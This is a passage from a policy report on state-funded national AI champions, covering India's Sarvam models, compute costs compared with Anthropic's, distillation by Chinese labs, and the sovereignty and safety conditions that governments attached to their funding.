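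Sarvam announced its 30B and 105B models at the Delhi summit in February 2026. It trained both from random weights, in India, on the Mission's chips. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports 16 trillion training tokens for the smaller model and 12 trillion for the larger, with a substantial share in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Only about 2.4 billion of the smaller model's weights and 10 billion of the larger model's are active for each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per training token, the two runs together took about 9.7 × 10²³ operations, slightly less than Upstage's Solar Open 2 alone.

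That much computing would take roughly 800,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips running at a third of their peak speed, which would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million at ordinary rental prices. Experiments and post-training would make the total several times higher. Still, for about the price of an office building, the state got two models trained from scratch and a stake in the company.

The models are far from the frontier in general ability. In April 2026, the 105B model scored 18 on the Intelligence Index, while OpenAI's open model of similar size scored 33.

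### Why a language model may need Indian letters

A model reads text as tokens, which are produced by a tokeniser that splits the text into pieces. A tokeniser built mainly from English text keeps common English words whole but splits Hindi or Odia words into many small pieces. Customers pay by the token and each token takes time to produce, so the same sentence costs more and arrives more slowly in Odia than in English. The model also has to learn from fragments that carry little meaning.

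Sarvam built its own tokeniser for all 22 languages and reports the largest reductions in token counts for those with the least text online, such as Santali and Manipuri. Chariot went further with a method called IndicShift. Most Indian scripts descend from a common ancestor and have matching letters for the same sounds, so Chariot mapped 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters. Words common to Hindi and Bengali can then have similar spellings in the model's input, so what it learns in one language helps in the other. Chariot reports up to 2.5 times fewer tokens for Indian text than with OpenAI's tokeniser, and a gain of 5 to 8 percent in Indian-language performance for the same compute, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

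The best technical argument for training from scratch is that a model learns its weights around one fixed set of tokens, so a developer who replaces the tokeniser afterwards has to repeat part of the training. But Abu Dhabi's Jais team got large gains in Arabic by adapting an existing model, so the advantage isn't decisive. Nobody in India has published a comparison between a model trained from scratch with an Indian tokeniser and a strong foreign model adapted with the same data and chips.

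### How good the models are in Indian languages

Sarvam's main evidence is its own test. The company wrote 110 prompts in English, 50 of them general chat and the rest science, mathematics and coding. It translated each into 22 languages, in both the native script and the Latin letters people use in text messages, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90 percent of its comparisons on average and 84 percent in the technical subjects. The 30B model won 89 and 87 percent, respectively.

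Those are large margins, and the test usefully includes Latin-script text, which many foreign tests leave out. But the prompts are translated from English, so they don't test knowledge of Indian law, farming or schoolbooks. The developer also designed the test, and developers usually do well on their own tests. Win rates also depend on the opponents, and a ministry would learn most from a comparison with Gemini 3, which marked the answers. If Gemini 3 can judge Santali well enough to mark them, it may also write Santali well enough to make a domestic model less necessary.

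Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports the government's claim that some of the Mission's models beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, "especially in document understanding". This is plausible for a narrow skill such as reading a scanned land record in an Indian script, which depends more on the right training data than on general intelligence.

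On 22 November 2026 Sarvam released an improved version of its larger model and placed it in the class of cheap, lightweight models that Google calls Flash-Lite. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that, in Sarvam's internal testing, the model averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, compared with 74.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 66.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

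The price is ₹25 (about $0.28) per million output tokens. A user on X gave it as $0.15, against $0.85 for the Google model, but at $0.28 the gap is about threefold, unless he was averaging input and output prices. A compressed version runs on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, which a district hospital or a small bank could afford.

### Who uses them

There is much less evidence of adoption than of releases. Sarvam uses Sarvam 30B in Samvaad, its system for automated customer conversations, and the 105B model in its assistant, Indus. In July 2026 it also launched a platform for banks, government bodies and start-ups that want to build their own Indian-language models, with new base models of 7 billion and 70 billion weights (*Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026)).

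When the ministry selected Sarvam, it planned to use the company's model in public services such as 2047: Citizen Connect. Neither Sarvam nor the ministry appears to have published how many citizens use these services. The government told parliament in August that public institutions had deployed 20 AI products, but these came from hackathons and innovation contests, not from the foundation-model teams.

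The best-documented public service, the state translation and speech platform Bhashini, opened in July 2022, before the Mission began. It supports more than 36 languages with over 350 small AI models and has more than 450 active customers. Its app had 1.2 million downloads by February 2026, fewer than one for every thousand Indians. Downloads understate Bhashini's reach because customers can build it into their own services.

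Foreign models carry most of the traffic. Kumar, who sells tokens for a living, estimates that India consumes a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them. No Indian developer has published a figure that contradicts his. At three trillion tokens a day and ₹25 per million tokens, the home market would bring Sarvam at most about $300 million a year, even if it won every customer.

### The row over Chinese models

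In November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that lets customers use several models through one connection. It offers Sarvam 105B and models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Google, all running on chips in India. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) describes the anger at a company that had been a main advocate of Indian independence in AI. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reports that co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned the same week that foreign models could make India a digital colony.

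Kumar replied that Sarvam had used the subsidised chips to train its own model and had bought the chips for Token Factory privately. Krishnan found no misuse of the Mission's support. He pointed out that AI companies need revenue and that government departments also use open-weight models to keep data in the country (Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026)).

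The defence is sound on the narrow charge, and Mistral had begun hosting Z.ai's GLM three months earlier for much the same reason. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame the policy rather than Sarvam, arguing that India picked champions without building the industry around them and that Sarvam's choices follow from that. The dispute fits their argument, since a company with enough buyers for its own model would have less need to sell other people's.

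### Is good enough enough?

The argument that a model behind the frontier is good enough is that most requests are ordinary. A farmer who asks in Marathi how to claim crop insurance needs a model that understands his speech, answers quickly and costs the state almost nothing per call, but it doesn't have to prove theorems. A model a year or more behind the frontier can do that, and each new version will do it better.

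But he also needs the answer to be right, and the Indian models are weakest at this. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) includes a knowledge test that penalises wrong answers but not declining to answer. Sarvam 105B scored −60 and Sarvam 30B scored −72, because both gave wrong answers when they should have abstained. Developers can reduce the harm by connecting a model to official documents, and the November version may abstain more often. Until an outside test confirms that it does, fluency in Marathi isn't enough for a public service if the model gets the insurance deadline wrong.

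Foreign models are improving in Indian languages too, and their makers don't have to choose between languages and general ability. A domestic model's lead in Odia could disappear within a release or two. The remaining reasons to use it would be price and control over data, and an open foreign model on an Indian server offers both.

Indian officials act as if the country needs more than sufficient models. In June 2026 Krishnan asked the United States for assurances against sudden cut-offs in access because India wanted to build models such as Anthropic's Claude into its digital infrastructure, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). The Mission is also now supporting Sarvam's work towards a model with a trillion weights, about the size of Mistral Large 4.

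India can afford the training run. Even if its chips needed three times as many hours as Mistral's, the run would cost about ₹113 crore ($13 million) at ₹65 per chip-hour, less than a tenth of the foundation-model fund. But a model of that size would probably leave Sarvam some distance behind the leading developers, as Mistral is, and competing with the Chinese models in its own catalogue.

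## Whether state backing changed the outcome

By December 2026 none of the seven governments had a champion at the frontier. This doesn't show that state backing was the problem, because private laboratories without it have fallen behind too. Sceptics argue that state backing cannot produce a frontier developer because frontier training costs more than these states pay, the cost rises faster than public money arrives, researchers and customers stay with the leading companies, and governments give champions work other than building the best model. The arguments about cost and the speed of funding are the strongest.

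### What the states pay and what a frontier laboratory spends

The documents Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in autumn 2026 give the best public account of a frontier laboratory's costs. The company's compute and infrastructure costs were about $8.9 billion from January to June 2026, nearly four times what they had been a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). By the third quarter they were running at almost $40 billion a year. The table compares these costs with public funding for national champions.

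| Country | Public money counted | Public money per year | Private money alongside it, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Bpifrance's estimated share of four funding rounds, over three years | $60–210 million | About $6 billion |
| Germany | An open-model grant, plus all of Aleph Alpha's 2025 sales | Under $55 million | About $540 million, announced in 2023 |
| Canada | Compute subsidy and Cohere stake, over five years | $260 million | Up to $3.9 billion in the same round |
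| United Arab Emirates | Estimated compute for K2 Horizon | $40–150 million | None known |
| South Korea, 2026 | Chips lent to contestants | $180 million | Undisclosed |
| South Korea, 2027 | Frontier programme and two finalists' chips | $3.5 billion | About $8 billion expected |
| Japan | 1 trillion yen over five years | $1.2 billion | Undisclosed |
| India | The whole IndiaAI Mission, over five years | $240 million | $300 million for Sarvam |
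| Anthropic, for comparison | Compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | None | $40 billion a year |

Several of these figures overstate state support. The German figure counts all of Aleph Alpha's 2025 revenue as state contracts, and the Indian one includes skills courses and data platforms, although the fund for foundation models is only about $34 million a year. The French figure understates support because it leaves out contracts whose value isn't public.

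At the top of each range, the seven states together pay about $2.3 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Japan. That would cover three weeks of Anthropic's computing bill. Korea's new programme raises the total to about $5.7 billion in 2027, enough for seven weeks. But Anthropic mostly rents its computing, whereas Korea is buying chips that it will use for years. The chips account for about $2.9 billion of Korea's 2027 figure. Spreading their cost over four years would reduce that figure by a little over $2 billion, to about $1.4 billion.

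Part of Anthropic's compute spending goes to serving customers, which a champion with few customers doesn't have to match. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers, so research took 60 percent. That share has probably fallen since, because revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, while compute spending was less than four times as high. If research now takes only a third, Anthropic still spends about $13 billion a year on it, more than five times what the seven states spend in total.

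A final training run costs much less than that. In the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs took 10 to 23 percent of research compute. For a leader spending $13 billion on research compute, the final runs for all its released models would cost $1.3 billion to $3 billion a year. Japan's yearly budget would almost cover the low end of that range, leaving nothing for the experiments a laboratory uses to decide which run to attempt.

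Private money can't close the gap for most champions. In France, it supplied at least nine-tenths of what Mistral raised, so the state is a minor investor in a company that is still far too small. It is also hard to say that public money attracted the private investment. The link is clearest in Korea's frontier programme, where the state will invest only if private investors match it, but the programme hasn't found any matching investors yet. All the multi-year public commitments in the table add up to about $13 billion, while Anthropic offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, or $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

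Anthropic, however, used up only about $10 billion of its investors' cash on the way to the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Customers and suppliers had in effect financed the rest of its growth. The $10 billion is less than the $12 billion that Korea hopes to assemble from public and private sources. A government of moderate size could have afforded such a loss if it had started early enough and its champion had found the customers.

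### Money that arrives late

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. Japan's yearly subsidy to Noetra is now nearly three times that amount, which matches Anthropic's annual rate of spending in early 2024. Korea's 2027 budget matches Anthropic's rate around the start of 2025. The same dollars buy more computing now because chips have improved, but the leading labs get the better chips too.

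The leader's spending keeps growing between a state programme's funding decision and its first use of the chips. At fourfold growth a year, that spending doubles every six months. Korea's officials proposed the frontier programme's budget in September 2026 and plan to start in March 2027, by which time the leader's spending would have doubled. Japan's ministry chose Noetra in June 2026, and the data centre should open in June 2028. Over those two years, the leader's spending would rise sixteenfold, or ninefold at the threefold yearly growth that Josh You finds for OpenAI. A fixed five-year budget therefore shrinks relative to the leader's spending every month, even if the ministry pays on time.

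Private lenders moved faster. In November 2025 Anthropic, with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, announced $50 billion of American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) had identified nearly $50 billion of debt. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which earns money when Google's chips sell, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on the bulk of the guaranteed debt and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which also ranks last for repayment.

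A state could offer a guarantee, as Broadcom did. This would need no cash at the start, and the champion could order chips as soon as lenders agreed, without waiting for each year's budget. The seven countries mainly use grants, shares and lent chips instead. A guarantee works best for a company with revenue to pledge. Anthropic's infrastructure debt was about five and a half times its annualised revenue when it announced the plan. At that ratio, Mistral could borrow about $5 billion against the revenue it forecasts for the end of 2026, and Cohere about $1.3 billion against its 2025 revenue. If the champion failed to pay, taxpayers would owe the whole shortfall at once.

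Governments can move quickly. Korea's National Assembly approved the funding for frontier models within three months of the proposal, and Abu Dhabi doesn't need a parliament's consent. The bigger problem is that a ministry fixes the amount in advance, while lenders will lend more as a company's sales grow.

Private funding carries its own risk. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur about $448 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) points out that the company's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for such plans, and that demand may be nearing saturation. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then to $16.8 billion, so growth has slowed.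 If the leading companies had to cut their spending, state-backed developers, whose funding arrives slowly, would fall behind by much less.

### Do researchers and customers stay with the leaders?

Customers have chosen the leading developers. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Mistral's forecast, Cohere's recurring revenue and Aleph Alpha's sales together come to about 1 percent of the August figure.

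But customers don't stay with one leader. At the start of 2025, Anthropic's revenue rate was a thirteenth of OpenAI's August rate, and by the middle of 2026 it had overtaken OpenAI. Anthropic warns in its filing that its revenue depends on use and that "much of it is not subject to long-term contractual commitments". Mowshowitz attributes its slower third quarter partly to complaints about its models and to a strong rival from OpenAI. Customers who switch this readily would presumably try a French or Korean model if it were the best. They choose the leaders for quality, so a company loses customers mostly because its models are behind. The lost sales then help keep it behind, since it can get fewer chips for its next model.

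The evidence on researchers is thinner, and some of it contradicts the sceptics. Former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral and Cohere, and the UAE attracts more leading AI researchers than it loses. Salaries needn't be the obstacle. Z.ai, which follows the frontier closely, spent $72 million on its entire staff in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is roughly $144 million a year, well within Japan's budget. A champion may have more trouble offering chips, because only a few employers can let a researcher test an idea on 10,000 of them.

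### Champions with other jobs

Governments ask champions for more than capability. Korea's judges put weight on use by the public, India wants its languages served, Japan wants robots, and Cohere says its Canadian plans will create more than 1,500 jobs. The Korean contest is the clearest example of how these other goals can count against a capable model. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the eliminated Motif 3 the best open model from outside China at the time.

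Keeping Motif in the contest would not have put Korea at the frontier. The state would have given it the use of about 1,000 chips for six months, worth about $30 million, which is roughly what Anthropic spends on compute in seven hours. The other goals affected which model the Korean state supported, but a contest judged only on benchmark scores would have had the same budget. In some countries, the goals also changed because frontier capability was out of reach. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, for example, turned to Emirati Arabic after its largest model was no longer among the best.

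The World Economic Forum considers such choices sensible, arguing in *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) that a country does better to manage its dependency risks, build on its strengths and choose partners than to make every layer of the technology itself. Under that approach, a champion that focuses on local work instead of the frontier is doing its job. The sceptics' complaint applies only where a government also promised to match the leaders, as Korea's did.

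### Chinese developers and distillation

Chinese companies are the strongest counterexample to the argument about cost. Their best models trail the American frontier by an average of seven months, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed by four, although their budgets are nearer to Canada's than to Anthropic's. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million in half a year, according to Epoch AI. Both lost heavily. Z.ai had expenses of $312 million and revenue of $27 million in that half-year. Investors accepted these losses, and both companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

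The Chinese labs don't show that state backing works, because the state's role varied. Investors including Hangzhou city funds put more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) into Z.ai in 2025, and other local governments followed, so Z.ai looks much like a national champion. By contrast, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. Alibaba was a large early investor in Moonshot, which went on to make the strongest models of these labs. China also has a large pool of researchers and many firms copying from one another, conditions that the Canadian or French government can't create with one grant.

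Distillation partly explains the low budgets. A developer sends many questions to a stronger "teacher" model, collects its answers, often with the reasoning steps or actions that led to them, and trains its own "student" model to produce the same answers. The student still needs ordinary pre-training, so the developer still has to pay for a large run. But distillation replaces some of the expensive work that follows, such as paying experts for good examples and running experiments to find which training tasks improve the model.

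Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, the answers would have cost about $650,000, less than 0.5% of MiniMax's spending on research compute. Anthropic is a competitor of MiniMax, but at these prices a developer can cheaply buy answers to train on from any model whose owner sells access to anyone.

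It is harder to say how much of the Chinese success came from distillation. Denain and Wu treat spending a large share of research compute on final runs as a sign of copying, but this test is inconclusive here. MiniMax's share of 23 percent suggests copying, but it depends on a guess about the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the video models lowers the share to about 12 percent, the same as Z.ai's, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the video experiments. The only evidence of copying by Z.ai is a report that GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, which could come from AI-written text on the web.

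A national champion could also use distillation, training its model on another model's answers, but within limits. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing models from Claude's answers, and a company in Toronto or Paris is easier to sue than one in Shanghai. Distilling an open-weight model, as MBZUAI's institute did with DeepSeek and Kimi, is legally safer. Either way, the new model mostly learns what the original can already do, so distillation can bring a follower to within a few months of the leader but is a poor way to overtake it.

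The Chinese record therefore weakens the claim about cost without refuting it. A good team can follow the frontier on a few hundred million dollars a year, which six of the seven states could afford. No Chinese company, with or without state money, has led the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Private laboratories that fell behind

Many private laboratories with similar money did no better than the national champions, which suggests that state backing was not what held the champions back. Inflection AI, a Californian start-up, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, three times what Anthropic spent on compute that year. Nine months later Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling services to businesses. Adept, another American start-up, raised more than $400 million and gave up training its own general models in 2024, when Amazon hired its leaders.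 Neither had state backing, but both changed course much as Aleph Alpha did in 2024.

Meta's record is evidence that money does not decide everything. It is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, and it led in open-weight models for two years. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, and it then reorganised its AI research and offered enormous pay to rivals' staff. No Meta model had one of the ten highest scores on the Epoch index in September 2026.

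Since most private attempts fail, seven failed public ones prove little. If a well-run champion had a one-in-five chance of reaching the frontier, seven independent attempts would all fail about 21 percent of the time (0.8⁷). The probability of seven failures falls below one in twenty only if each attempt's chance of success is above roughly 35 percent. The record therefore shows that state backing does not reliably produce a frontier developer, but it is too small to distinguish a policy that never works from one that occasionally does. Cohere and the Indian start-ups also never seriously tried to reach the frontier, which leaves even fewer attempts to count.

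### What would have happened without the state

| Champion | Would it exist without the state? | Would it have raised its money? | Would it have trained its models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes | Most of it | Yes |
| Aleph Alpha | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Cohere | Yes | Most of it | Yes |
| Abu Dhabi's two laboratories | No | No | No |
| Korea's contestants | Yes | Mostly | Probably smaller or later |
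| Noetra | Probably not | No | None released yet |
| Sarvam | Yes | Probably | Perhaps not from scratch |
| BharatGen | No | No | No |

These answers are judgements, and some are firmer than others. Cohere is easier to judge because it had trained models for about five years before Ottawa's first large commitment in 2024, and it raised $500 million from investors in 2025. State money may have determined the size of its latest funding round and will help keep its headquarters in Canada.

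Mistral came closest to the frontier in July 2024, before the army agreement and the European fund, which suggests that the state had little to do with its best result. Mistral fell further behind as public support grew, but this doesn't mean the support did harm, since the leaders' spending was rising much faster than Mistral's over the same period. The argument is weakest on political endorsement, because nobody can tell whether ASML would have invested €1.3 billion in Mistral if the French president had ignored the company.

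Sarvam shows that a government can change a company's choices without spending much. Sarvam could probably have paid for the final runs of its first from-scratch models itself. Its public role created the pressure to train from scratch, because critics expected a company chosen by the government not to start from a foreign model.

In Korea, state-provided chips probably matter far more to Upstage than to SK Telecom or LG. In Japan, Noetra might have existed as a smaller joint venture without state backing, because SoftBank had already built a 460-billion-parameter model on its own. But 44 companies are very unlikely to have pooled their engineers without the ministry's trillion yen.

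All of this evidence has the same flaw. Governments chose these firms, usually because they already looked strong, so comparing them with other start-ups in the same country would credit the state with strengths the firms had anyway. Governments can also step in when a firm is in trouble, which makes their support look ineffective. Rejected applicants offer a fairer comparison. India turned down most of its 506 proposals, and if officials published the scores, researchers could compare the companies just above the cut-off with those just below it. Korea offers a smaller comparison of the same kind. Motif lost its place in August 2026 and Upstage kept its own, so their next models will give a hint of how much the state's chips help, though one company on each side is too few for a firm conclusion.

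### The defenders' case

Defenders of national champions seldom rest their case on having the best model in the world. Kan and colleagues start with the risk of losing access to leading models. They cite the temporary ban on Fable 5 and the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra, and they think the leading companies may eventually stop selling outside access to their most capable models. Foreign open-weight models are only a partial substitute because their licences are getting stricter. Moonshot, for example, requires any company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models to sign a separate agreement before offering Kimi K3.

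This is a serious argument, but it also undermines the strategy of following the leaders cheaply. If the leaders closed their models to outsiders, nobody could distil from them, and staying a few months behind would cost more just when a country most needed its own model. A champion would then need a much larger budget than most of the seven have provided. The argument therefore justifies Korea's frontier programme better than Germany's €14 million.

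Keeping talent at home is the best-supported of the other benefits. Engineers who gained their experience on GENIAC grants now lead Noetra's model development, and some of Mistral's researchers would probably otherwise work for American companies. The benefit lasts only while those people stay. Aleph Alpha's researchers are about to join a company run from Toronto, though many may remain in Heidelberg.

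The case is weaker that a credible national model gets a country better terms from foreign suppliers, which it should do by letting the country walk away. The UAE obtained its chips by promising investment and cutting ties with China, and Falcon doesn't appear to have had any part in the bargain. India already had Sarvam's models when it asked Washington for assurances about access to American ones. A country whose model is far behind the frontier has little leverage in a negotiation over Claude. The model may still help with ordinary purchases, such as translation for a ministry, where it is a real alternative.

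State backing is easier to defend for local services, such as those in Emirati dialect or Santali, because foreign companies may neglect such small markets. But a country can get these services by adapting an open model, as the Jais team did, for much less than a national champion costs.

A champion might still help a country compete at the frontier later. A team that has trained a trillion-weight model has knowledge that no consultant can teach, and it could use a sudden increase in funding far faster than a new team could. But as long as the leaders' spending quadruples every year, the cost of catching up grows faster than any team's experience. Having an experienced team becomes valuable if spending levels off, if cheaper training methods appear, or if a government decides to pay a hundred times more. Korea's frontier programme will be the first real test, because it may give teams that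 have trained on about 1,000 chips ten times as many.

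## What governments asked for in return: sovereignty conditions and safety commitments

A government that funds a national champion can attach sovereignty conditions, such as terms on where the company is based, who owns it, whom it employs or who controls its data. It can also ask for safety commitments, which are promises to test a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, to limit them or to report them. Laws and industry pledges can also impose safety duties, whether or not the company receives state money. The seven governments attached many sovereignty conditions to their funding but hardly any safety commitments, and most champions have been too small to fall under the strictest laws.

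### Canada's terms

Canada has published the clearest terms, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). In return for up to C$1.6 billion, Cohere has promised to create at least 1,000 well-paid technical jobs in Canada and commit at least C$1.7 billion to extra computing infrastructure there, both by 2030. It will stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, invest in Canadian research partnerships, and offer opportunities to students and recent graduates. It will also keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The government will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its progress.

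Anyone can check where a company is incorporated. The headquarters promise is nearly as easy to check but means less, because Cohere plans to have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. The government can count the jobs once it sets a starting headcount and decides whether staff gained through an acquisition count as new. The jobs target is demanding, since the merged company will have only somewhat more than 1,000 staff across both continents. The infrastructure promise depends on what "commit" means, since Cohere could sign a long lease in December 2030 and meet the target before spending most of the money.

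The safety promise is the hardest to measure. Cohere already works with the institute, so it can "keep working" with it without doing anything new. The published terms don't require Cohere to let the institute test a model before release, or to delay a release if the institute finds a problem. The institute also began with only C$50 million for five years, about a thirtieth of what the government may put into Cohere. The regular reports may cover safety, though the government's examples of their contents are jobs and investment. Even if they do, the commitment is so loose that Cohere could hardly fail to meet it.

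### Germany's one-euro stake

On 26 November 2026, Knauth (2026) reported in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* that the German federal government would buy a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro, with extensive special rights. The finance ministry had approved the purchase. Cohere makes similar promises to Germany, including to make the country more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. The government is also considering a larger stake.

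The government probably obtained these rights because Cohere needed its approval to take over Aleph Alpha. Cohere had been offering reassurance since April, when finance chief Francois Chadwick told Mukherjee and Ersen that the company would work with European infrastructure and maintain Europe's sovereignty requirements. In September, Cohere (2026) advertised "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" as part of the deal.

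Shares like this, often called golden shares, usually let a government block a sale or a move abroad. The digital ministry's spokesman described the purpose of Germany's rights but not the rights themselves, so it isn't clear whether they include a veto. The EU's highest court has struck down several golden shares since 2002 because they restricted the free movement of capital, so broad rights might not survive a legal challenge. Nobody has put a figure on the German jobs or investment either. If Cohere has to choose between hiring in Montréal and Heidelberg, Canada can withhold an instalment, while Germany can only point to a general commitment.

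### Conditions in the other five countries

France puts its conditions mainly into contracts and seldom publishes the terms. A possible exception is the binding agreement that France and Germany planned to sign with Mistral and SAP, the German business software company, by mid-2026. According to BMDS, Germany's digital ministry, the agreement would settle governance, scope and financing, and administrations would start using selected applications between 2026 and 2030. The EU may also set criteria that would favour Mistral without naming it. heise online described possible requirements that cloud and AI providers would have to meet before serving European administrations or critical services.

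South Korea's main condition was that contestants train their models from random weights. The science ministry enforced it, eliminating Naver Cloud for using a borrowed image encoder. Judges could reward safety, but the contest didn't require it. The ministry praised LG's model for risk management, for example, but didn't say what LG had done to earn the praise.

Japan's main control over Noetra is the yearly review. The most important condition still to be tested is access for companies outside the consortium. Some of Noetra's 44 shareholders compete directly with these companies, and a publicly funded model would serve Japan badly if outsiders could use it only on worse terms. Noetra hasn't released a model yet, so nobody can tell how it will treat outsiders.

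India subsidizes chips for approved developers on the condition that they use them for approved work. In the dispute over whether Sarvam's Token Factory met that condition, the IT ministry found no misuse. The ministry may well be right, but it had chosen Sarvam and runs the subsidy, and it doesn't appear to have published usage records that would let others check.

In the UAE, the conditions came from abroad, in exchange for American chips. Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 also came with an assurance agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments. These terms mainly protect American technology from diversion and don't require anyone to test Emirati models for dangerous capabilities.

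### The promises made in Seoul

At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would assess severe risks, at what level it would consider them intolerable, and what it would do to stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

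Five of the sixteen original signatories have been national champions: Cohere, Mistral, Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists all sixteen by country. Four more companies signed later, and the British government last added names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025. None of the twenty is German, Japanese or Indian. At the same summit, LG AI Research and SK Telecom signed a more general business pledge that didn't require a framework.

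*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, includes frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Of the five champions, Cohere, G42 and Naver had published one, and Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute had not. Nine of the other fifteen signatories had published one, the same 60 percent rate. State backing therefore made no visible difference to whether companies kept this promise. In January 2026, however, South Korea dropped Naver, the only contestant on METR's list.

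The three frameworks differ greatly. Naver assesses its most capable models every three months, or sooner if their performance has grown sixfold. G42 sets capability thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks, and it must apply stronger security and tighter limits on use when a model crosses them. Cohere concentrates on harms its business customers might face, such as insecure code, and doesn't set a capability level at which it would stop. All three are among the twelve that METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

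Publishing a framework is an easy requirement to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks, with a median of about 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54 percent. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. The frameworks are supposed to be more detailed than promises like Cohere's to Canada, but they share this weakness.

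The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Mistral last of nine developers, with an F and a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and seven outside experts awarded the grades on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments but still hadn't published a safety framework sixteen months after the deadline. It also hadn't submitted a report under the G7's voluntary reporting scheme or answered the institute's questionnaire. The reviewers criticised its leaders for playing down severe risks.

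The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Mistral may test more than it publishes, but in April 2026 the European Open Source AI Index found no paper, training code or datasheet for Large 3, the company's flagship at the time. Even the top-ranked company, Anthropic, got only a C+.

### How three governments fought the EU's rules in 2023

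Mistral and Aleph Alpha influenced the EU's AI Act, which now applies to them. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, regulated uses of AI such as hiring software and contained no special rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of foundation models. That autumn, Spain, which was leading the negotiations for the member states, worked on a compromise that would put the strictest duties only on the most powerful models.

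In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act, and negotiations broke down. The three governments circulated a joint paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish a model card, a document that describes what a model can do and where it fails. They would face no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risks lay in how people used AI, and that strict rules for the models themselves would hurt European developers before they could catch up.

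The champions made this argument too. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wanted the law to cover products but not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former minister turned Mistral shareholder, warned that the Act could kill the company. Aleph Alpha pressed the same case in Berlin. It is hard to say how much the companies changed the governments' minds, because Macron and several German ministers were already worried about regulating too early. But Mistral, then seven months old, and Aleph Alpha, which had just announced its $500 million, gave ministers concrete examples of what the rules might damage.

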